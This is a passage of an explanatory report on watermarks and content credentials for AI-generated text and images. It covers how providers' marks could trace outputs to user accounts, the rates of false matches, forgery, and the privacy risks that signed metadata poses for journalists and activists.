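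OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, works a little differently from Claude's. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast". textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of those odds. One might favour "grey" by 60 to 40 and another "overcast" by the same margin, so the versions average out to the original odds. The key selects a version, and the model makes a fresh random choice using those odds. A detector with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

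The text watermark can be hard to detect. OpenAI tested it with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, using a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The detector identified 69.0% of the watermarked texts in Spanish, the best result, but only 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI says it can strengthen the signal in languages where detection is weak.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI limits automatic text watermarking to ChatGPT users in the EU. API customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on for any supported model. Users of a writing app built on OpenAI's models may therefore receive watermarked text because the app's developer turned it on.

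OpenAI says its signals "do not include details about the user, organization, or prompt", which is a narrower promise than Anthropic's. The number in a Paint picture doesn't include such details either, and OpenAI's statement would still be true if its marks contained request identifiers. The company doesn't say that they do, and its text detector reports only whether it found a watermark. But the wording doesn't rule out identifiers in images, where SynthID can carry a message.

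*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system Google uses on all its AI-generated imagery. Google DeepMind had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A separate program adds the watermark after the AI has made the picture, so the system works with any image model. The team treats finding the watermark and reading its message, the *payload*, as separate problems. They write that adapting the payload lets them serve "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios".

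That phrase shows that Google's mark can do more than distinguish AI pictures from others. It doesn't show that Google identifies individuals, since the "users" could be companies that put the watermark in their own products. A payload that names an image model wouldn't identify anyone, but one with a request number would put Google in Microsoft's position. The choice of payload could affect many people, because Gowal and colleagues expect companies to check most content shared on the web for watermarks, including on social media and in search. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that Google also uses SynthID for text, audio and video.

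### Prompts and names in file metadata

The content credentials these companies describe contain little personal information. Neowin's *Invisible watermarks are coming to images generated using DALL-E* lists the fields that Microsoft's Azure cloud attaches to pictures from DALL-E, an OpenAI image model. They identify the file as an AI-generated image, name the software, and give the time when the software created the credential. None contains a prompt, a user name or an account number, though an operator could use the time to search its logs. Microsoft 365 lets people choose whether to put a visible watermark on AI images, but adds metadata either way.

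Other image tools have recorded much more. Office Watch suggests that people who want to avoid Microsoft's number run Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, on their own computers. Many who do so use AUTOMATIC1111, a program that by default writes the full prompt into every PNG file it saves. Midjourney, a commercial image service, has given downloaded pictures file names that begin with the user's name and the opening words of the prompt. Anyone who has the file can read these details without a key or a company's records, although the user can remove them by renaming the file or deleting its metadata.

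In the table, "possible" means that a mark could lead to a user only through the operator's records.

| Provider and output | Type of mark | Stated contents | Link to a user | Can users switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, text | Zero-bit watermark | Claude was probably involved | None, according to Anthropic | No setting described |
| Anthropic, files | Content credential | Claude made or processed the file | None, according to Anthropic | No setting described |
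| Microsoft, Paint and Photos | Multi-bit watermark and content credential | AI origin; Li also found a 128-bit number for each request | Possible; Microsoft has not said whether it keeps the link | No; Paint's setting controls only the visible logo |
| Microsoft, DALL-E on Azure | Content credential | AI origin, software and time | Possible, by matching the time to logs | No setting described |
| OpenAI, images | SynthID watermark and content credential | An OpenAI tool processed the file; the credential can add which tool and when | No user details, according to OpenAI; a request number would make it possible | No setting described |
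| OpenAI, audio | SynthID watermark | An OpenAI tool processed the file | No user details, according to OpenAI | No setting described |
| OpenAI, text | textGrain watermark | An OpenAI tool probably processed the text | No user details, according to OpenAI | ChatGPT in the EU: no setting described. API: off until the customer turns it on |
| Google, images | Multi-bit SynthID watermark | AI origin and an adaptable message | Possible, depending on the message | No; Google marks all its AI images |

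## How can a mark identify an account, and how often would it be wrong?

None of the providers in that table says it uses its marks to identify users. An operator could identify users in four ways. It could write an account number into every output, give each account its own key, or issue a new number for each request and log which account made it. It could also search a store of everything its service has generated, which requires no mark.

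All four can name the wrong person in two ways. In a *false match*, content with no mark happens to fit somebody's account. In a *mix-up*, the operator reads a real mark as someone else's. The difference matters to the person accused because a false match can tie their account to a text or photo that no AI touched.

### An account number in every output

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a mark can identify an account. When a user registers, the operator assigns the account a string of bits and saves it in a database. The service then hides that string in every picture the user generates. To trace a picture later, the operator runs a decoder, compares the result with every string in the database and names the account with the closest match, if it is close enough.

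That proviso is essential, because a decoder returns a string for any picture, including one with no mark. A service with a billion accounts would need 30 bits to give each one a different number. Since 30 bits allow about 1.07 billion numbers, an unmarked photo that decodes to a random string would match some account about 93% of the time.

Spare bits reduce accidental matches, but they help much less when the operator has to tolerate errors. There are about 281 trillion 48-bit strings, so only one random string in 281,000 belongs to any of the billion accounts. However, compression and cropping often flip some of a picture's bits, so the operator has to accept near matches. For any 48-bit string, 213,053 strings (including itself) differ from it by four bits or fewer. An operator that accepts any string with at least 44 of 48 bits matching is therefore 213,053 times as likely to match a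 random string to any given account.

The table shows how often an unmarked picture would match at least one account if the decoded bits were fair coin flips and the operator had given each account a different number, chosen at random.

| Bits in the mark | Bits that must match | A million accounts | A billion accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.09% | 93% |
| 48 | 48 | under 0.000001% | 0.0004% |
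| 48 | 45 | 0.007% | 6% |
| 48 | 44 | 0.08% | 53% |
| 64 | 58 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

Measured rates can come close to these. In *CLaW*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) hid 48-bit account numbers in AI images and matched them against a million simulated users. When they required 44 matching bits, 0.05% of unmarked images matched an account (about three in a test set of 6,000). The system traced 98.5% of marked images correctly. Requiring 45 bits cut the false matches to 0.01% and the correct traces to 97.3%, though the 0.01% is based on very few cases, less than one image per test run. Both results are good for a service with a million accounts. With a billion accounts, the 44-bit rule would wrongly match more than half of all unmarked images to an account.

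Gowal and colleagues expect companies to check most of the pictures on the web. At that scale, even a tiny error rate would produce many false matches. A rate of 0.01% would produce 100,000 for every billion unmarked pictures checked.

The operator could require more bits to match, but damaged pictures would then fail the test. When Song and colleagues used a phone to photograph marked images on a screen, their decoder recovered 84.21% of the bits on average, or about 40 of the 48. *TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from information theory to estimate how many accounts a damaged mark can still distinguish. If each of *k* bits flips independently with probability *p*, about *k*[1 − H(*p*)] bits of information survive, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For the phone photos, *k* is 48 and *p* is about 0.158, which leaves nearly 18 bits, enough in principle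 to distinguish about 200,000 accounts but not a million.

A longer mark would help, but Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between the length of the message, the quality of the picture and the mark's ability to survive handling.

AI editing tools damage marks more than compression does, and the damage depends on the tool. Wu and colleagues gave 100 simulated users different 100-bit marks and ran the marked pictures through two AI editors. One watermarking method, RoSteALS, identified the right user 97.5% of the time after the first editor and 24.9% after the second. Another, VINE-R, identified the right user 52.9% of the time after the first and 92.2% after the second. The two editors had changed the pictures by nearly the same amount, so an operator can't tell from how different a picture looks how well its marks will survive.

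Wu and colleagues' own system learns to mark pictures for one particular editor, and it reached 87.5% accuracy among 500 users. About one edited picture in eight would be traced to the wrong user, even though the test pictures came from the same pool as the training pictures. The system also always returns a user, even for an unmarked picture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a real service would need a rule for deciding when a picture matches nobody.

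### Choosing numbers that are hard to confuse

An operator can reduce mix-ups by choosing account numbers that differ from one another in as many bits as possible. When Jiang and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts with random 64-bit numbers, some pairs differed in only eight bits. If a detector misreads four of those eight bits in a picture from one account, the result is equally close to both accounts' numbers.

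Finding the best possible number for each new account is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of accounts grows. Jiang and colleagues used an approximate method that takes 24 milliseconds per account. With 100,000 accounts, the two closest numbers still differed on 17 bits, so a picture's mark can have any eight bits wrong and still be closer to its own account's number than to any other. The operator in their tests accepted at most six errors, so nearly every marked picture that passed would lead to the right account.

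The tests supported this for unaltered pictures. The mark identified the right account for more than 94% of each user's pictures, and the rate was below 98% for fewer than 0.1% of users. Accuracy stayed high after moderate JPEG compression. Almost none of 1,000 ordinary images matched an account, although a sample of that size can't reliably detect a match rate as low as one in 10,000.

For larger services, Jiang and colleagues relied on theory and calculated that with 100 million users, at most 6.00% of ordinary pictures would match some account. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 46% for a billion users. The table above gives only 0.5% for the same length and threshold, because it assumes that each bit of an unmarked picture has a 50% chance of matching an account's, whereas Jiang and colleagues allowed for up to 55%. Their measured rates were well below the theoretical ceiling,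 so 46% is probably too high. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that a small bias in the decoder can greatly increase the rate of false matches.

The operator can also compare a picture with fewer accounts. Jiang and colleagues point out that it might leave out users it trusts, or use other evidence to pick out suspicious accounts. If it checks 50 accounts instead of a billion, it should expect 20 million times fewer accidental matches.

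Text has less room for an account number, but recent methods fit one into a few paragraphs. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered 32-bit messages from 200 tokens of text 89.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90.01% extraction accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens, even after paraphrasing. If an operator used 32-bit messages to number a billion accounts, a random message would match one of them 23% of the time. *WeaveMark* therefore reserves part of the signal to show only whether a mark is present, so an operator can check for a mark before trusting the account number. *PURA* (2026) lists the time of generation and the model version, as well as the requesting user, as information that a text might need to contain.

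This method relies on a list that matches accounts to their numbers. If the list leaked, anyone with a decoder could use it to identify the account behind every marked output already in circulation. The operator could issue new numbers but couldn't recall old outputs, just as Xerox couldn't recall its DocuColor pages. Even without the list, anyone with a decoder can link an account's outputs because they all contain the same number.

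### A separate key for each account

The operator can instead give each account its own key, like the separate books of digits in the Monopoly comparison. It creates the key when the user registers and stores it with the account. To trace a text, the operator runs the detector once with each key and names the account whose key gives the highest score, if that score passes a threshold.

Each extra key adds another chance of a false match. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts with any one key, and the tests are independent. With 16 keys, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. With a million keys, one per account, an unmarked text would match about 10,000 accounts on average.

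*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the overall false-positive rate for *M* keys as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*, where *p* is the rate for each key. To keep the overall rate at 1% with a million keys, an operator needs a rate of about one in 100 million per key. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) also finds that the risk of false attribution grows with the number of users.

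A stricter test needs more text. Suppose that, on the one-layer detector described earlier, unmarked text averages 0.5 and a marked text averages 0.6. With one key and a 1% false-positive rate, the marked text counts as a match after about 135 tokens, or a short paragraph. With a million keys and the same overall false-positive rate, it needs about 790 tokens, which is more than a page.

Fernandez and colleagues tested how a strict threshold affects identification by simulating users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens. They held the overall false-positive rate to one in a million. With ten users, their two methods identified the right user for 61% and 69% of the texts. With 10,000 users, those figures fell to 46% and 55%. (Their discussion gives roughly the same result for 100,000 users, which doesn't agree with their table.) They never identified the wrong user, because the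 texts that might have led to that error fell below the threshold. Most errors in such a system are missed texts, which are better for innocent users than false identifications.

With looser settings, the errors affect people who wrote their own text. Fu and Russell (2025) found in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* that false detections rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. Those rates are high partly because Fu and Russell searched for the best-performing thresholds instead of fixing a low false-positive rate in advance. In their remedy, which resembles Park and colleagues' extra layers, some words carry a shared mark that shows only that AI wrote the text, and the rest identify the user. With 2,000 keys, this cut false detections to 9.5%. But it left fewer words to identify the user, and the share of texts classified entirely correctly fell from 72.1%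 to 68.9%.

These calculations also assume that the words in an unmarked text behave like independent coin flips, which sometimes isn't true. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a short, unwatermarked text about a genus of insects called thrips. It repeated the same formatting characters so often that the detector, which counted each repetition as new evidence, put the odds of such a score arising by chance at one in 10²¹. When they made the detector count each repeated sequence only once, the false-positive rates in a million tests matched the theory for nearly every setting. Without this correction, an operator could wrongly accuse someone because a text contained repeated formatting, such as a bulleted list.

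Anyone who obtained the operator's list of keys could trace outputs to accounts. Because the same keys are used to write the marks, they could also produce text that appears to come from a chosen account.

### Sixteen accounts and twelve methods

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) test this route most directly in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*. They argue that researchers have mostly studied whether people can remove or forge marks and neglected what someone could learn by repeatedly reading one account's marks. For example, a police force that gets the keys for one investigation could keep using them to follow the same accounts.

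They tested twelve zero-bit methods, nine for text and three for images. One of the text methods was SynthID-Text, which Claude's watermark is based on. They gave each of up to 16 simulated accounts its own key and had every account answer the same prompts, so that differences in subject couldn't identify an account. For each key, they set a threshold that 1% of the other accounts' outputs would pass. They tested 100 outputs per account and counted a success only if the account's own key gave the highest score and that score passed the key's threshold. All twelve methods succeeded at least 96% of the time with 16 accounts.

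But a service with 16 accounts is very small. The 1% rate applied to each key separately, and Aremu and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a 1% rate overall.

The same study also tested whether an outsider could identify accounts without keys or a detector. The outsider collects outputs whose source is known, such as posts under a company's name, and trains an ordinary classifier to recognise each account. The test covered one method for marking text and one for marking images. With 100 labelled texts per account, the classifier picked the right one of 16 accounts 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 4,000 per account, its accuracy for text rose to 73.0%, and the right account was among its top three guesses 90.0% of the time. For images, its accuracy reached 91.0%.

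The classifier did little better than chance both when the outputs had no watermark and when all the accounts shared one key. These two controls support the conclusion that it told accounts apart by differences in their marks, not by some other difference between the accounts.

The text method, KGW, probably made the outsider's task easier. In the version Aremu and colleagues used, the key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary the model favours. An account's texts therefore lean towards certain pairs of words, which a classifier can learn. They suspect that methods which preserve the model's usual word choices would reveal less to outsiders, but they haven't tested this. In the image test, accounts differed in the shape and position of the hidden pattern as well as in the key, so the 91.0% may overstate what keys alone would reveal.

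The outsider in these tests also relied on 4,000 correctly labelled texts from one AI account, and few people publish that many under their own name. Each account kept the same key throughout, and nobody paraphrased the texts or edited the pictures before the test. The results show that an outsider could learn to recognise a prolific account, such as a company's, under these favourable conditions, but they don't show that anyone could do this to ordinary users.

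### When the person sought is rare

Aremu and colleagues also tested a search for one particular person, which an investigator or an angry employer might want to run. They chose one account at random as the target and trained a classifier to separate its texts from everyone else's. The classifier found all 100 of the target's texts, but it also wrongly assigned 48 of the other 1,500 texts to the target, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Its overall accuracy was 97.0%.

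How strong a match is as evidence depends on how common the target's texts are. In the test, they made up one text in 16, so 100 of the 148 matches were right, or about 68%. Now suppose the employee's managers search 100,000 anonymous documents, and she wrote one in every 1,000.

| | Documents | Matched to her |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote them | 100 | 100 |
| Others wrote them | 99,900 | about 3,197 |
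| **Total** | **100,000** | **about 3,297** |

Only 100 of the 3,297 matches, or about 3%, are her documents, although the classifier is no worse than before. Even to make half of the matches right, the managers would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

For all the routes, a match is much stronger evidence when other evidence has already narrowed the candidates than when it comes from a search of the whole web. In the Winner case, for example, the NSA found that only six people had printed the leaked report.

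### A request number and a log

A request identifier, such as the number in a Paint picture, can identify an account only through a log. When the operator issues the number, it records the number and the account in the log, and perhaps the time and the prompt. To trace a picture, the operator decodes the number and looks it up in the log.

Accidental matches are not a serious worry with 128-bit numbers. If the operator requires an exact match, the chance that a random number equals one already issued is about three in 10²⁶, even after ten trillion requests. A damaged number will almost certainly match nothing, so the operator will fail to identify an account rather than identify the wrong one. Even when the operator finds the right account, someone else may have been using it, through a shared password or a borrowed laptop.

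Outsiders can't use these numbers to link an account's outputs, but they require a more revealing record. A leaked log shows how often each person used the service and when, while a leaked list of account numbers shows only who has an account. If the log includes prompts, it also shows what each person asked for, including requests whose results they never shared.

Aremu and colleagues argue that a mark is useful even to an operator with such a log, because the log stays with the provider and covers only requests to its service, while the mark stays in the output wherever someone publishes it. When a picture turns up on a stranger's website, the operator can use the number in the mark to find the right log entry. Wu and colleagues intend a similar use for their account marks. The mark identifies a user, and the editing service then checks its own records of what that user requested.

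### A search of stored outputs

In the last route, the operator saves a copy of everything it generates, or a compact description of it, together with the account, and puts nothing in the output itself. When a suspect picture or text appears, the operator searches these records for the closest match. Gowal and colleagues list this kind of retrieval, which works like a reverse image search, among the methods a provider can use alongside watermarks.

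A search compares the content itself, so it can still work when the mark is gone. It can also reveal that someone has altered an output, if the operator kept a full copy. But it works only for outputs the operator kept, and Microsoft, for example, says it doesn't store the pictures people generate.

Long texts are unlikely to match by chance, but short or formulaic ones might. Many people could ask for a polite way to decline a wedding invitation and get nearly the same sentence. A search can also point to the wrong person when users supply the text themselves. If an editor pastes in a colleague's article and asks an AI to fix the commas, the stored output is almost identical to the article. A later search for the article would lead to the editor's account, although she wrote none of it.

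A leak of this archive would do the most harm because it would expose what the service wrote or drew for each user, such as answers to medical questions, drafts of resignation letters and pictures that users later regretted making.

### Forged and copied marks

A person can also deliberately put someone else's mark on an output, and an operator that trusts the mark will then blame an innocent account. *MetaSeal* (2025) attributes part of this problem to marks that don't depend on a picture's content, because they can be copied from one picture to another.

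Researchers disagree about how hard forgery is. Jiang and colleagues considered it difficult without inside knowledge of the system, and harder still if the aim was to frame a particular user. They tried one known attack on three newer kinds of image watermark, and it failed on all 1,000 test images for each kind. But the later *Reject and Report* (2026) describes successful forgeries against one of the three, the PRC watermark, by attackers who had only one marked image. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports that attackers could also forge text watermarks, putting a provider's mark on harmful text up to 87% of the time when the provider used one key. Choosing randomly among four keys cut this to as little as 1% in some tests.

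Those two studies are mainly about framing a company. If marks identified accounts, forgers could use the same weakness to frame individuals. People who publish a lot of marked work would be the most exposed because they give forgers the most material.

Someone can also be wrongly blamed without any forgery. Suppose a colleague adds an obscene caption to the employee's cartoon and posts it online. If the hidden number survives the edit and Microsoft kept a log, the number will correctly lead to her account, even though she didn't write the caption. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own system, which identifies the person who requested an edit, not the picture's owner or author.

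Spare bits and stricter thresholds don't help in these cases, because a copied mark can match perfectly. The operator could clear the employee by comparing the posted cartoon with the one its service made for her, but only if it had kept a copy.

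## What do signed content credentials reveal about creators and readers?

A content credential may reveal who created a file without the key, list of accounts or log that an operator needs to trace a watermark. Anyone with free software can open the record, which can include the creator's name. Even when it contains no name, a stranger may be able to work out who made the file.

### What the standard requires

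The core C2PA standard requires little information about people. According to C2PA's guidance for software makers, every standard record must include at least one *action*, which shows whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. The record also needs the hash, the signature, a description of the tool that built it, and the signer's *certificate*, in which a trusted issuer vouches for the holder of a signing key. A presentation by LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a branch of the Linux Foundation, describes the certificate as evidence of the tool, not of the person using it.

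Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, from January 2024, stopped using the term "actor" for humans and organisations, according to the version notes quoted in *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Since that version, the assertion types that the coalition controls can't include explicit personal information (C2PA, 2024). This wording still allows a camera model or a location, which might lead to a name.

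Most of the revealing fields are optional. Microsoft researcher Paquin (2025) gives a secure timestamp and a location as examples of what a camera may add. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 review by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, also lists the make of the lens, the types of edits and details about the creator. Software makers can also define their own assertions.

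A record can also include thumbnails and information about the source files, or *ingredients*, that went into a picture. If an editor crops a bystander out of a photo, a thumbnail of the original may still show her.

| Part of the record | Who decides to include it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | The core standard requires it | Which file the record belongs to |
| Tool description and first action | The core standard requires them | The program or device, and whether it created or opened the file |
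| Signature and certificate | The core standard requires them | Who or what signed, and which other files have the same certificate |
| Time, location, device details, later edits, thumbnails | The product maker or the user | When, where and how someone made the file |
| Verified name or account | The product maker or the user, through a separate extension | The creator or publisher |

### How a name gets into the record

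The separate extension comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and attach it to a file. The named party can sign some or all of the statements in the record. Adobe's inspection website shows CAWG's identity field alongside the core C2PA fields, so readers may not realise that the record combines two standards.

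Many creators want their credentials to identify them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* argues that audiences need a way to tell whether a post came from the person who claims to have written it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, adds that signer information can protect creators from impersonation and forgery. For example, a mayor whose face appears in fake videos has good reason to sign the real ones.

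A product may add a creator's name to a file without the creator realising. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a July 2026 report from a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, describes a hypothetical case, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software because her foreign distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country during setup. By default, the program uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it. Later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

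The program in this story could comply fully with the core standard's ban on explicit personal information, because the name is in the extension. C2PA's 2024 list of potential harms includes a similar problem with AI tools that require people to sign in and then put their personal details in the credential. If Paint put the employee's account name in her cartoon's credential instead of a request number, any colleague who opened the record could identify her.

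### How a record can identify someone who gave no name

A certificate can link files even if it names nobody. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for an agency such as Reuters without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a government could force it to identify her.

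If she has her own ordinary certificate, its serial number and public key will be the same in every file she signs with it. Suppose she also uses it to sign wedding photos for her business website. Anyone can then match the certificates and connect her name to the anonymous pictures. A DocuColor's serial number links pages in the same way, but finding it takes a blue light and some patience. (One-use certificates and zero-knowledge signatures, which a later section explains, can prevent such matches.)

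How much a match reveals depends on how many people share the certificate. If a company signs every customer's pictures with the same certificate, a match shows only that two pictures came from that company. Apple uses a version of this approach in the iPhone 18 Pro's optional Reference Image mode, which relies on Apple's own system rather than C2PA. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each camera sensor has its own key and signs the raw picture, which stays on the phone. To create a version the owner can share, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature and add Apple's own, which is the same on every Reference Image. The system doesn't need a location or the owner's identity.

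Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, praises this separation of trust from identity. But Apple can revoke all the images from a sensor it no longer trusts, so it can presumably tell which images came from that sensor.

Using a rare tool can also identify a creator. In another WITNESS scenario, which Techdirt also quotes, a human rights organisation records war crimes in a conflict zone. To protect its field staff, it leaves its name out of the footage's credentials, then submits the footage to a monitoring body, where it enters a semi-public record. In safer regions, the organisation signs its work openly because courts and monitors value knowing the source.

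All these files contain the signature of the same unusual tool. A government that wants to know who filmed the war crimes can search a service that indexes credentials from across the web and find dozens of the organisation's signed files with that signature. Few other groups in the region use the tool, and the government already knows that this organisation has people there. It can link the footage to the organisation without hacking, a court order or a surveillance programme.

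The organisation's protection depends on how many others in the area use the same tool. If 5,000 people there used it, a match would reveal very little, but with three users it would come close to identifying one of them. Castellanos and Santos (2026) write in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content has no provenance information. That limits how many people credentials can expose today, but it also makes those who do use them easier to single out.

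Times and places can identify someone gradually, even if no single picture reveals anything sensitive. WITNESS gives the example of a government that collects an activist photographer's records from an online repository and maps her movements over several months.

Suppose an anonymous photographer took pictures at three places in a city of a million people, and one in 100 residents was nearby when each picture was taken. If the three crowds were unrelated, about 10,000 people would fit the first picture, 100 the first two, and one all three. In practice, more candidates would remain because people who attend one protest often attend the next. But an investigator could narrow them further with other data, and C2PA (2024) mentions mobile phone data as one way to identify people who thought they were anonymous.

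### What a reader reveals by checking a file

A reader can check some credentials without disclosing the check to anyone. If the file contains the whole record and the software runs on the reader's own computer, the check may not need a server. C2PA notes that its standard can work entirely offline.

If the record is stored online, however, his software has to fetch it, and the server can log the request. The same applies when a social media site has removed the record and the software uses a watermark to look for a stored copy. The log could contain the reader's internet address, which gives his approximate location, along with the time and the file he was checking. WITNESS warns that, across a whole platform or country, such logs would amount to a map of who reads what. According to the passage Techdirt quotes, the C2PA specifications have no consent mechanism, opt-out or disclosure requirement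 for these requests. Yet C2PA's own design goals include giving users control over their "consumption data". (EU rules on what detectors may store belong to a later section.)

Even checking whether a certificate is still valid can reveal which certificate is being checked. An issuer may revoke a certificate after a thief steals the signing key, for example, so careful software checks its status. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, found that C2PA made this check optional out of concern for privacy. When software does perform it, the standard allows only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the software sends a query about one particular certificate. The standard forbids downloading a list of revoked certificates and searching it locally.

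Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA is wrong to favor OCSP requests over a list of revoked certificates, because the list is much better for privacy. Someone who downloads the list reveals only that they wanted it. An OCSP request also shows the server's operator which certificate is being checked. That is almost harmless if a million customers share the certificate, but if it belongs to one dissident photographer, the operator can learn that someone at the reader's IP address was looking at her work. If the check is optional, readers who skip it keep this information private but can be fooled by forgeries signed with stolen keys.

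Creators can leave similar traces when their software contacts a server to get a timestamp, check a certificate or deposit the record in a repository. WITNESS warns that the server logs could connect a device, a location and a time to a specific piece of content. Even if the filmmaker used the advanced settings to remove her name from the clip, a timestamp server could still log her internet address.

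### What the WITNESS report is based on

WITNESS launched its report in Geneva on 8 July 2026. The group's account of the event describes seven "adversarial scenarios" that about thirty experts reviewed. Besides the stories of the filmmaker and the human rights organisation, Techdirt summarises three others. In one, a government uses an "anti-disinformation" law to track down a reporter. In another, a local newsroom's hidden partnership with a foreign outlet becomes public. In the third, an anonymous video maker reveals his identity despite his precautions.

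These scenarios use fictional people to show what is possible. Expert review can help confirm that each step would work, but neither the scenarios nor the review can measure how often such cases occur. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), the summary of a talk at a conference of film and television engineers, also reports substantial privacy weaknesses when news organisations use C2PA, which suggests that the risks are not purely theoretical.

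WITNESS identifies three pathways to harm: regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. One example of regulatory misuse is a law that requires journalists to register with a national authority before their work can have verified credentials. A government could pass such a law without changing the C2PA standard. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what they can contain.

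The filmmaker's software is an implementation failure, because its makers chose a revealing default and hid the setting for changing it. The term "architectural capture" suggests control of the system's shared parts, such as its repositories or its lists of trusted issuers. C2PA's own harm assessment describes one way this could happen, in which "bad actors" demand that repositories hand over sensitive information.

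WITNESS still supports content credentials, which it helped to develop and considers increasingly necessary for restoring trust. It recommends red lines and governance mechanisms to enforce safeguards, and wants both in place before harm occurs. Mahsa Alimardani, the group's associate director, said at the launch that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* adds that technical standards alone are not enough. The example of compulsory registration supports this, since the standard permits identity fields for good reasons but has no way to distinguish a willing photographer from one whose government has forced her to register.

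### C2PA's safeguards and their limits

C2PA had acknowledged most of these dangers before WITNESS published its report. In 2024, C2PA's task force on threats and harms rated them for the early period of adoption.

| Potential harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People lose anonymity, often through accidental disclosure | High | High |
| Someone tracks readers who fetch records stored online | Moderate | High |
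| Someone searches credentials for files from a certain location | High | Moderate |
| Laws force journalists to identify themselves | High | Moderate |
| Someone uses repositories to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Low to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they and the WITNESS report don't independently confirm each other. C2PA based its ratings partly on WITNESS's earlier work. The lead author of the 2026 report also co-chairs the C2PA task force, according to *Jacobo Castellanos*, a short biography from Tech Policy Press. Both documents treat accidents and poor product choices as at least as pressing as deliberate government abuse.

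C2PA protects privacy mainly by giving creators a choice. It recommends that software let them opt in, preview the information before it is signed, and control anything that could identify them. The standard requires no sensitive information, permits anonymous and pseudonymous signing, and doesn't require anyone to store records online. For readers, it favours storing records inside the file and tries to keep software from contacting servers during ordinary viewing.

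But much of this is advice to the companies that build the products. The standard only "strongly encouraged" them to let creators control what goes into the record. The World Privacy Forum similarly warned that products could override the standard's privacy features, which include ways to remove some sensitive data. Its review, conducted between October 2023 and mid-2025, drew on the specifications, developers' public discussions and interviews with experts. It doesn't cover the conformance programme that C2PA opened in June 2025 to certify products.

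Using credentials is also less of a choice when refusing them has consequences. The filmmaker uses the software because her distributors insist on it. The World Privacy Forum notes that lacking a credential can count against a file, and C2PA itself rated it highly likely that people would discredit genuine pictures for that reason. People may therefore be less likely to believe a photographer who omits credentials for her own safety.

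Removing information later is harder than leaving it out. Suppose a photographer publishes a picture with her location in the record, then publishes a new copy without it. If the picture's watermark still leads to the first record in a repository, a reader can look it up and find where she was. C2PA acknowledges this risk and recommends that creators be able to delete stored records. C2PA also limits what can be removed from a record, because deleting an edit from its history makes the record invalid unless the software signs a new one.

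Google's Pixel 10 Pro takes another approach to location, putting GPS data in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. C2PA allows such gaps so that people can remove private details without invalidating the record. But Golaszewski and colleagues used the gap to insert a false location, and a certified checking tool displayed it without a warning. They also replaced timestamps without detection. Someone could therefore use a credential to falsely place a photographer at a riot, and an investigator who trusted the display might believe it. The researchers propose additional signatures that would allow removal without this weakness.

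Young and colleagues, whose priority is to help readers recognise fakes, recommend steps that could make removal harder still. They want social media sites to let people download a picture's complete record, including where someone edited it, and they favour watermarks that can recover a lost record. Both steps would help a reader who suspects a fake, but they would also preserve any name or location that the creator had failed to notice. Today, such details often disappear. They leave open whether repositories should form one central collection or remain separate, and call for more research. A central collection would make it easier for a reader to check a photo, but also for a government to find the photographer.

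## Who gains from traceability, and who pays for it?

A mark that identifies the user behind an output works equally well for a detective looking for a blackmailer and a manager looking for a critic. People who want such marks are usually thinking of the detective, while their opponents are usually thinking of the manager.

### The case for identifying users

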